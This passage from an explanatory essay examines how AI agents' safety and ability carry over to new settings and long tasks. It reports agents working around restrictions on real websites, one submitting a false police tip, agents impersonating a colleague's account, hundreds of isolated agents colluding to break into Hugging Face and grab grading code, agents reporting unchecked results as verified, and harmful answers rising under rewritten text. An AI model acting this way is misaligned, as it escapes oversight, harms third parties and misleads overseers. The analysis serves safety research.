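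To test whether the models had failed to see what would happen, the researchers asked three of them to predict the result of the old action after the update. In the cases where the models had stuck to that action, they correctly predicted the harm 271 times out of 320, or 84.7%. GPT-5.4 predicted equally well whether or not it had changed its answer. This fits the distinction between Millidge's claim and Soares's, because the models could usually judge the outcome, but their actions didn't depend on that judgement.

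In 76% of 121 written explanations for these failures, the model rejected a whole type of action whatever the circumstances. It wouldn't take the drastic step because it had learned that drastic steps are bad. Caution had worked in training as a substitute for avoiding harm, much as going right had worked as a substitute for getting the coin, but after the update, caution no longer avoided harm. These failures don't mean that the models were trying to cause harm.

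Much of the rigidity may also be reasonable doubt about the update. Telling seven models that the update was unverified raised their average rate of sticking to the old answer from 25.0% to 44.4%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 17.2% to 78.1%. Calling the update verified lowered the average only slightly, to 22.5%, and telling the models to reassess which option was best lowered it to 19.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as a fabrication or a trick in 14 of the 21 explanations examined.

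It's hard to call this a plain defect, because the saboteur with a note about the backup folder could easily fool an agent that believed every notice that the usual rule no longer applied. In 24 handwritten cases like the file server, where the new fact came from a monitor or sensor, the problem nearly disappeared. Of six models, the worst stuck to the old action less than 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. These cases differ from the dilemmas in other ways too, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the 32.4% depends heavily on how the agent learns the new fact.

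The 24 cases also showed a weakness in the software that some companies use to check an agent's actions. Three checkers that received only the proposed action missed every trap, because "wait and log it" looks harmless. A checker that also received the state of the system caught all 24.

### The same request in a new form

Choi and Kwon changed the facts but not the language. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote text with a simple, reversible rule that kept its meaning but made it look unlike ordinary writing. The models first had to learn to work in this form, either through fine-tuning (further training on examples) or from examples in the prompt. The researchers then tested them on both the original and rewritten text, using 100 questions each from general knowledge, school science, arithmetic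 and a set of harmful requests.

Other people have used rewritten text to attack models, but Li and colleagues set their rule without regard to how much harm it would produce, so their experiment is closer to an unfamiliar situation than to an opponent's search. No one would encounter this situation by accident, though, and the researchers say their conclusions apply most directly to this controlled setting.

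The table gives the fine-tuning results. Each cell has the percentage for ordinary text first and the percentage for rewritten text second.

| Model | General knowledge | School science | Arithmetic | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before adaptation | 79.3 → 0.0 | 90.7 → 0.0 | 85.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, adapted | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
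| Llama3-8B, adapted | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B, adapted | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapted | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B, adapted | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

On rewritten text, adapted GPT-4.1 mini scored about ten points lower in general knowledge and no lower in science or arithmetic, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Two models don't fit this pattern of losing safety while keeping most capabilities. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost all its arithmetic ability on rewritten text but still gave harmful answers two thirds of the time. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to four in five requests even in ordinary text, so its safety had little room to decline.

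In Li's experiment, the fine-tuning itself did some damage, though the change of form did far more for every model except Mistral. In ordinary text, none of GPT-4.1 mini's answers were harmful before fine-tuning, but 13.3% were afterwards. Further training doesn't always have such an effect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept 84% of their safety gains after later training to be more helpful.

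Fine-tuning can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared in models that learned the new form only from their prompts. Gemini 3 Flash kept nearly all its ability, with no score changing by more than 7.3 points, but its harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. Its general knowledge score also fell more than Gemini's, which the paper attributes to a reserved style of answering in the new form. The gap between the two models suggests that developers have some control over how far safety carries over.

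There is a more serious objection to the headline figure. A tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful examples in the new form, so the models might simply have learned to be harmful there. To check this, the researchers varied the share for Llama3-8B:

| Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
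| 5% | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 79.7% |

Harmful examples made the results worse, so the 74.3% for GPT-4.1 mini probably overstates the effect of adapting a model with harmless examples. But Llama3-8B learned the new form from harmless examples alone and still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the requests, compared with 1.7% in ordinary text. Behavior other than refusal also changed. In the new form, adapted GPT-4.1 mini sided with a user's mistaken opinion 70.3% of the time instead of 56.0%, and it relied on a stereotype in 28.7% of ambiguous cases instead of 7.3%.

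### When incompetence looks like safety

The first row of the table is the most useful for interpreting safety results. Before adaptation, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on every task in rewritten text and gave no harmful answers. A tester who tried only the harmful requests would have recorded a perfect safety score, but the model couldn't do anything in this form, harmful or not. Adaptation let it work with rewritten text, which exposed the gap in its safety training.

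Li and colleagues produced the same illusion in reverse by corrupting the text given to an adapted Llama3-8B. With 5% random deletions, the model scored 62.0% on arithmetic and gave harmful answers to 64.3% of the requests. Both figures fell below 19% with 20% deletions and below 2% with 40%. Judged by its harmful answers alone, the model seemed to become safer as the text got worse, but its arithmetic scores fell too.

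Making the model less competent did not reliably prevent harmful answers. Inserting stray characters instead of deleting real ones reduced its arithmetic score to zero at the 40% level, but it still gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the requests. A model can apparently recognise enough of a garbled request to comply with it, even when the same level of garbling leaves it unable to do arithmetic.

A low rate of harm in an unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has checked that the model can work there. This matters especially when a company replaces a model with a better one. Suppose the old storage agent never deleted anything from a new type of disk because it couldn't operate it. The company might conclude that its backups on those disks were safe, and then install a new agent that can operate the disks and so could delete the backups.

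### Training that did carry over

Several experiments suggest that safety training can carry over to unfamiliar situations along with ability, so doing more of it may be worthwhile. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that an agent can finish without breaking any stated rules, although it can earn the most by breaking one. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs with the help of an outside service, but may send it only a limited number of requests. Shen trained one copy of a small language model on the task reward alone, and another on the same reward minus a fixed penalty for any run that broke a rule.

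When the limit was tight, the original model broke the rules in 27.1% of runs, the copy trained on reward alone in 75.0%, and the copy trained with the penalty in 8.3%. When the limit was looser, the copy trained with the penalty used the extra requests and did 96.5% of the possible work, compared with 83.4% for the original model, so the penalty didn't just make it more cautious. Choi and Kwon found that many models lack this flexibility.

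The trained behavior also held up when Shen changed the wording of the permissions and the size of the allowance, and when he replaced a shared total with separate limits for each account. It extended to release tasks that the agent had never trained on, in which the rules change partway through. For example, the owner might revise a testing rule after a report has already passed, so that the product is fine but the report is out of date. On 32 of these tasks, both agents completed all the work, but the one trained with the penalty did so without breaking a rule 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the one trained on reward alone.

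The penalty's effect transferred less well when the new task differed more from training. Agents trained only on repairing software and reporting the results were tested on allocating resources under a limit, where the penalty reduced profitable violations from 45.2% to 27.4%. Bad habits also transferred. In a set of 25 games chosen for illustration, an agent trained on reward alone cheated in 68% of runs, compared with 32% for the original model.

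Shen tested a single small model and built the training and test tasks by the same method, so they probably resemble each other more than two real workplaces would. But *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) reports a similar result with more varied tasks. A defence built from 55 file-handling tasks also protected agents working with eight other kinds of tools, including databases and online shops. Attacks on these agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time without the defence and 0% to 6.8% of the time with it.

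Moving from conversation to action seems harder. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. Shen's agents learned from the consequences of their own actions and applied the lesson to other actions. A model that has only practised refusing politely in conversation is much less prepared to decide what to do with a disk full of someone's backups.

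### Where ability and safety come apart

The symmetry claim fails most clearly when someone teaches a system to work in a new setting without extending its safety training to that setting. Li's adapted models are the extreme case, but there is reason to expect milder ones, because people notice and fix failures of ability quickly. If a company moves its storage agent to a new type of disk and the agent can't free any space, the company finds out on the first day and fixes the problem. But it may not find out that the agent no longer recognises backups until the agent has deleted one. Ability therefore tends to catch up with a new setting before safety does.

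When the shift destroys competence, the effect on safety depends on whether the safe behaviour takes skill. Refusing a request takes none, so a badly confused model can score zero on its tasks and perfectly on refusals. The claim fails here too, though in a way that makes the model look better. Other safe behaviour does take skill, because the agent has to recognise that a folder is really a link, or that a process is scrambling files, before it can act safely. A shift that confuses it about disks will confuse it about these as well, so ability and safety probably do fall together for this kind of behaviour.

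Shen's results and the relocated-coin results suggest that the gap is not inevitable. In both cases, safety or the intended goal carried over once training included enough situations in which the right conduct and the convenient substitute led to different actions. To judge whether a system's safety will carry over to a new setting, a developer can compare the variety of its safety training with that of its training for the work itself. The developer should then test both safety and task performance in the new setting, because a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

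## Failures that accumulate over long tasks

An agent can fail at a long task even if every step is easy and the situation is familiar. A storage agent that handles each folder correctly 99% of the time will probably mishandle at least one of a hundred folders. Whether this ruins the job depends on the mistake and whether the agent can repair it.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If every step succeeds with the same probability p and the agent can't repair any error, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, so the horizon is

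H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right drops below a 50% chance of success at step 69, while one that gets 99.9% right reaches that point at step 693. A test of single steps would barely show the difference, but the second agent can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that progress can therefore seem to slow down on short tests while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

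In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same formula. He argued that models that generate text step by step are doomed, and that fixing the problem would take a major redesign. If each token has some chance e of making the answer permanently wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

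The mathematics is right, but an exponential decline can be very slow. If e is one in a hundred, an answer of a thousand tokens is almost certainly wrong, but if e is one in ten million, the model can write a million tokens and still be right 90% of the time. The formula doesn't determine e, so it can't show that any particular length is too long. It also assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, and that the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions for their own derivation and trace them to LeCun, but real models violate both.

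### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task that only its length could make difficult. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

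The accuracy of individual steps also fell as the runs went on. The models may have struggled because they had more text to read, or because that text included their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the invented history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length explained part of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it also occurred in larger models. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and they suspect that a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

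Models that write out their reasoning before answering mostly did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. None of these models is newer than 2025. The best evidence that errors lead to more errors therefore comes from using models without written reasoning, which few people would now choose to do for a long task.

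### Recovery

The second assumption matters more. Suppose an agent makes an error in a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do lasting harm. The hazard rate is then e(1 − r). If the agent errs in 5% of its steps and never recovers, its chance of success drops below 50% at step 14. If it repairs 98% of its errors, its hazard rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of success stays above 50% until step 693, the same as for an agent that errs in only 0.1% of its steps and never recovers. Counting an agent's errors is therefore a poor way to estimate how long a task it can handle.

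Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined what happens when recovery fails. They collected 95 failed runs, mostly on research questions, from six multi-agent systems, and had an AI model read each run in full and trace the failure to its origin. The original error usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and was most often a bad decision or a made-up fact.

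In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify some results noted that the distances to a list of gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any run. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, so they soon got stuck in the same way. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were at fault, and the agent would have followed them into the same failure again.

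The sample doesn't show that agents rarely recover, because it contains only failures and so excludes every run in which the agents caught an error and went on to succeed. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and no human checked a sample of the AI model's labels. Where humans had already labeled the decisive mistake, the AI model placed the origin of the failure within one step of it 59% of the time. Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. In one part of the larger collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs, and in nearly all of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

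Still, an agent that fails despite having the contradicting evidence is easier to help than one that never had it. The researchers judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures, but they didn't test this by rerunning the agents with a checker.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this horizon measures the difficulty of a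 task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% horizon. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

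Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicted that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6% that a constant hazard would imply.

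In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It has a second adjustable number, k, which lets the hazard change over time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

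(½)ˣ, where x = (t/T)ᵏ.

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The human value was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point, but k hardly changed between generations.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, k strongly affects the chance of success on tasks much shorter or longer than ten hours. For example, a 40-hour task is four times the horizon. If k is 0.6, 4 to the power k is about 2.3, so the chance of success is (½)^2.3, or about 20%.

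| | k = 1 | k = 0.6, typical agent | k = 0.37, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | half a minute | 0.4 seconds |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents are therefore better at very long tasks and worse at very short ones than the constant-hazard model predicts. But there is good reason to distrust the top row, since no task takes 0.4 seconds. Ord makes a similar point by comparing Hamilton's curve with METR's. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, which here would mean ten minutes instead of half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Readers who need a 99% horizon therefore can't calculate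 it from a published 50% horizon.

A falling hazard also doesn't show that agents become more careful as they go. These curves compare success on short tasks with success on long ones, rather than following a single run over time, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk of failure and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step. The average risk at the first step is 1%. If it stayed constant, 37% of runs would get through a hundred steps without failing. But 57% do, because the average risk falls as runs on the risky tasks fail and drop out.

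METR's data contain this kind of mixture. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the half-life describes the collection of tasks better than it describes any single run. The hazard could rise within each run, as it did in the running-total experiment, and still seem to fall across the collection.

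Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

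### From an hour to a working week

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements and presented its evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate at which it grows tenfold in a year.

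The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but these are also the hardest to time. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

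Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, and agents do worse without these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and this conversion may account for part of the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it, given its size. The gap also fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

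METR's definition of a task also leaves out the way the risk of error compounds across separate problems. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. That makes sense for measuring capability, but if a company needs all thousand answers to be right, an agent that gets each one right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of succeeding.

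### Keeping a rule for a thousand steps

Most rules are like the thousand maths problems. The storage agent, for example, has to keep the backups safe in every job, however unrelated the jobs are. If the agent has a chance v of breaking the rule at each step, its chance of keeping the rule for n steps is (1 − v)ⁿ, which has the same form as the chance of completing a task. So far the symmetry claim holds, since more steps mean more chances of both kinds of failure.

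The two formulas give different results when errors can be repaired. Suppose an agent makes a task error in one step out of a thousand and breaks a rule just as often, but repairs nine in ten of its task errors. After a thousand steps, it has a 90% chance of still being on course to finish the job. If it can't undo its violations, it has only a 37% chance of having kept the rule. Someone who measured only how often the agent slipped would think its capability and safety were equally brittle.

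An agent can reverse some violations, but only if it notices them and goes back. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The task failed, and the account kept its new name after the run ended. Returning the agent to an earlier state wouldn't have changed the name back. The 95 failed runs can't be used to estimate how common such damage is, because in nearly all of them the agents never touched a system that anyone else used.

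A task error that the agent can't repair also tends to end the project, but a violation may not. An agent that deletes a backup to free some space can keep working, and may delete another. Better agents get more opportunities to break rules in each project because they no longer fail at step 50. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time horizon, v has to halve every 3.6 months to keep the risk per project constant. The risk per hour of work wouldn't change if v stayed the same, but longer projects may also give people fewer natural moments to check what the agent has done.

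But the formula for rules is cruder than the one for tasks, because v is far from constant. Most steps give the storage agent no chance to delete a backup, and some safety decisions happen only once. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks of three lengths in a simulated environment. Refusals did not fall steadily with length, as they should have if extra steps simply gave harm more chances to occur. Many models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often on the longest tasks than on the shortest.

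Part of the explanation is that some agents couldn't manage the longer tasks and the test counted their failure as a refusal, the same illusion that rewritten text produced. But Ma and colleagues also found that agents mostly judged a task before starting and then stopped looking for harm. Because one judgement covers the whole task, the risk of error doesn't compound with each step, but nothing later corrects a wrong judgement. Planning also seemed to interfere with the judgement. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Thinking which tool to use at each step, its refusals rose from 27% to 70%. The requests were harmful from the start, so the experiment gives little information about an agent that begins with honest work and breaks a rule halfway through.

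Long runs can also cause an agent to lose a rule entirely. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on the distance between what a model can do in one step and what it can reliably complete over many. Typical failures include agents losing track of an earlier decision or drifting from the goal they were given. One possible cause is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the software around it often summarises or discards older material and may leave out something important. If the summary includes the folders still to clear but not the sentence about backups, the agent will continue competently without that rule. People may not notice, because losing a prohibition can make the work go more smoothly, whereas losing a detail of the task usually causes noticeable trouble.

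### When the obstacle is a rule

Persistence is much of what makes an agent good at long tasks. When a command fails, the agent tries another, and when a website doesn't load, it looks for the same information elsewhere. But if the obstacle is a deliberate restriction, the agent breaks a rule by working around it.

Anthropic described many such cases in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report covers only cases that went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often Claude stops when it should.

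In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A failed task usually shows up in the results much sooner.

Training may make this difference worse. Developers often train agents by reinforcement on the final outcome, so a run earns a reward if the result is correct, whatever happened on the way. If an agent adds up some file sizes wrongly, notices and recounts, it gets its reward because of the recount, and training strengthens the habit of checking. If an agent opens a folder without permission, realises this and stops to report it, it gets no reward for the report and may lose its reward for the task if stopping leaves the job unfinished. Training on outcomes would then teach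 agents to recover from task errors but not from violations, and it would also teach them to commit violations that help finish the job.

A developer can weaken this effect by including the rule in the final check. Testing whether the backups still exist at the end of the run would penalise an agent that deleted them, and might teach it to restore a copy. But the final state of the disks wouldn't show that the agent had read a private file or messaged a stranger, so the developer has to examine the agent's steps to detect those actions.

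This is mostly an argument from how training works. Shen's experiment supports part of it, since training on task reward alone made rule-breaking much more common, but it didn't measure whether agents repaired their violations. Anthropic's cases fit the argument but don't show that training caused them. Chen and colleagues found that a single reward or pass mark becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers are responding by scoring individual steps. They also warn that the scores used for training and those used for testing may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If neither score treats a broken permission as a setback, an agent could do well on both while routinely breaking permissions.

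### When many agents work together

A group of agents may be able to do more than a single agent's failure rate suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also reported, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

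Sharing work can almost cancel the compounding of errors. If a project has ten stages and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each one, an agent working alone finishes about once in a thousand attempts. With ten agents working separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1%. But if all ten can continue from the furthest point any of them has reached, the group has about a 99% chance of finishing, because it gets stuck only when every agent fails the same stage.

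Those figures assume that the agents fail independently and that a failed attempt has no consequences. Copies of one model share many weaknesses, so a stage that stops one copy may well stop them all, and a clumsy break-in attempt can alert the system's defenders. METR's counts also don't include how often each agent failed, so nobody can calculate from them how much the agents gained by cooperating. But the agents did cooperate, on a large scale and without permission, so a time horizon measured on one agent is not a safe upper limit for a group.

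Adding agents to a group makes it more likely to finish a task, since only one member has to get through each stage, but less likely to keep a safety rule, since every member has to keep it. Pass@k and pass^k differ in much the same way. But independent lapses can't easily explain what happened at Hugging Face. If each of 1,200 agents had had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack, about one would have joined. Since about 700 did, either the situation made joining likely for each agent on its own, or the agents influenced one another through the message board, somewhat as a model that reads wrong sums produces more of them. Running the same evaluation with agents that really are isolated would help distinguish these explanations. If most of them still attempted the attack, testing a single agent could have revealed the problem in advance, but if hardly any did, developers would have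 to test agents in groups.

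## Failures that differ from one run to the next

Two runs of the same evaluation can give different results even if the agent and the task stay the same. An agent that fails because of this sampling variation may well succeed if it is run again. This makes such failures tolerable in some jobs, but in others even one failure in ten thousand runs is too many.

### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the randomness is deliberate. Software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value, called a seed, into a series of random-looking numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how one draw can change what an agent does. Given the same complaint, a customer-support agent might ask a question in one run and look up the account in another, and it then works from different information in each run.

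Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

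The differences between runs come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers, so one person's answer can depend on how busy the service is.

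These errors are tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature zero, they change the output only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At higher temperatures, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers came out the same. This fix makes generation slower, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

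An agent's results also vary between runs for reasons outside the model. A web page may change, or a tool may take too long to respond, and fixing the random seed prevents neither. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous computing set-ups. The scores of leading models often differ by less than that. Someone who sees only two different scores can't tell whether the difference comes from causes like these or from sampling variation.

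### One average, two kinds of agent

For independent runs that each succeed with probability p, the earlier measures of at least one success in k runs and of k successes in a row are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

Pass@k comes from code-writing benchmarks, where a programmer can generate many programs and keep one that passes the tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents whose every run matters, such as customer service agents. The agents handled requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, using the company's database and following its written policies. The main test of success was whether the database ended up in the one correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded about 61% of the time on the shop tasks but completed fewer than 25% of the tasks in all eight runs.

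That drop looks severe, but it would have been far worse if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task. The chance of eight successes in a row would then have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and much less so on others, which the 61% average hides. Two invented agents show how much an average can hide:

| | One run | At least one of six runs | All six runs |
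|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first agent is better for someone who can run it six times and pick out a good result. The second is better for someone who can't check the results but can learn which tasks to give it.

GPT-5 fell between these extremes on tasks near its time horizon. As the previous section described, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on a third and varied on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, so GPT-5's pass^6 was about one third and its pass@6 about two thirds. "Always" isn't a very strict standard here, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six 53% of the time. Still, the figures suggest that rerunning GPT-5 would have helped on the roughly one third of tasks where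 its results varied and wasted money on the third where it always failed.

Measuring pass^k takes some care. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and a tester runs it twice. Squaring the observed success rate gives 100%, 25% or 0%, depending on whether the agent succeeds twice, once or not at all. The average of these estimates is 37.5%, which is too high. Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting combinations. If c of n runs succeed, they divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

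pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

This gives the right answer when averaged over many such tests. Both measures are now common in agent testing. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, uses them to distinguish agents that can succeed from agents that succeed reliably.

A τ-bench score reflects more than the agent's sampling variation, because another language model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time. The score also mixes capability with safety. An agent fails the task if it breaks a policy and so changes the wrong record, but it can still pass if it processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

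### Failures too rare to show up in tests

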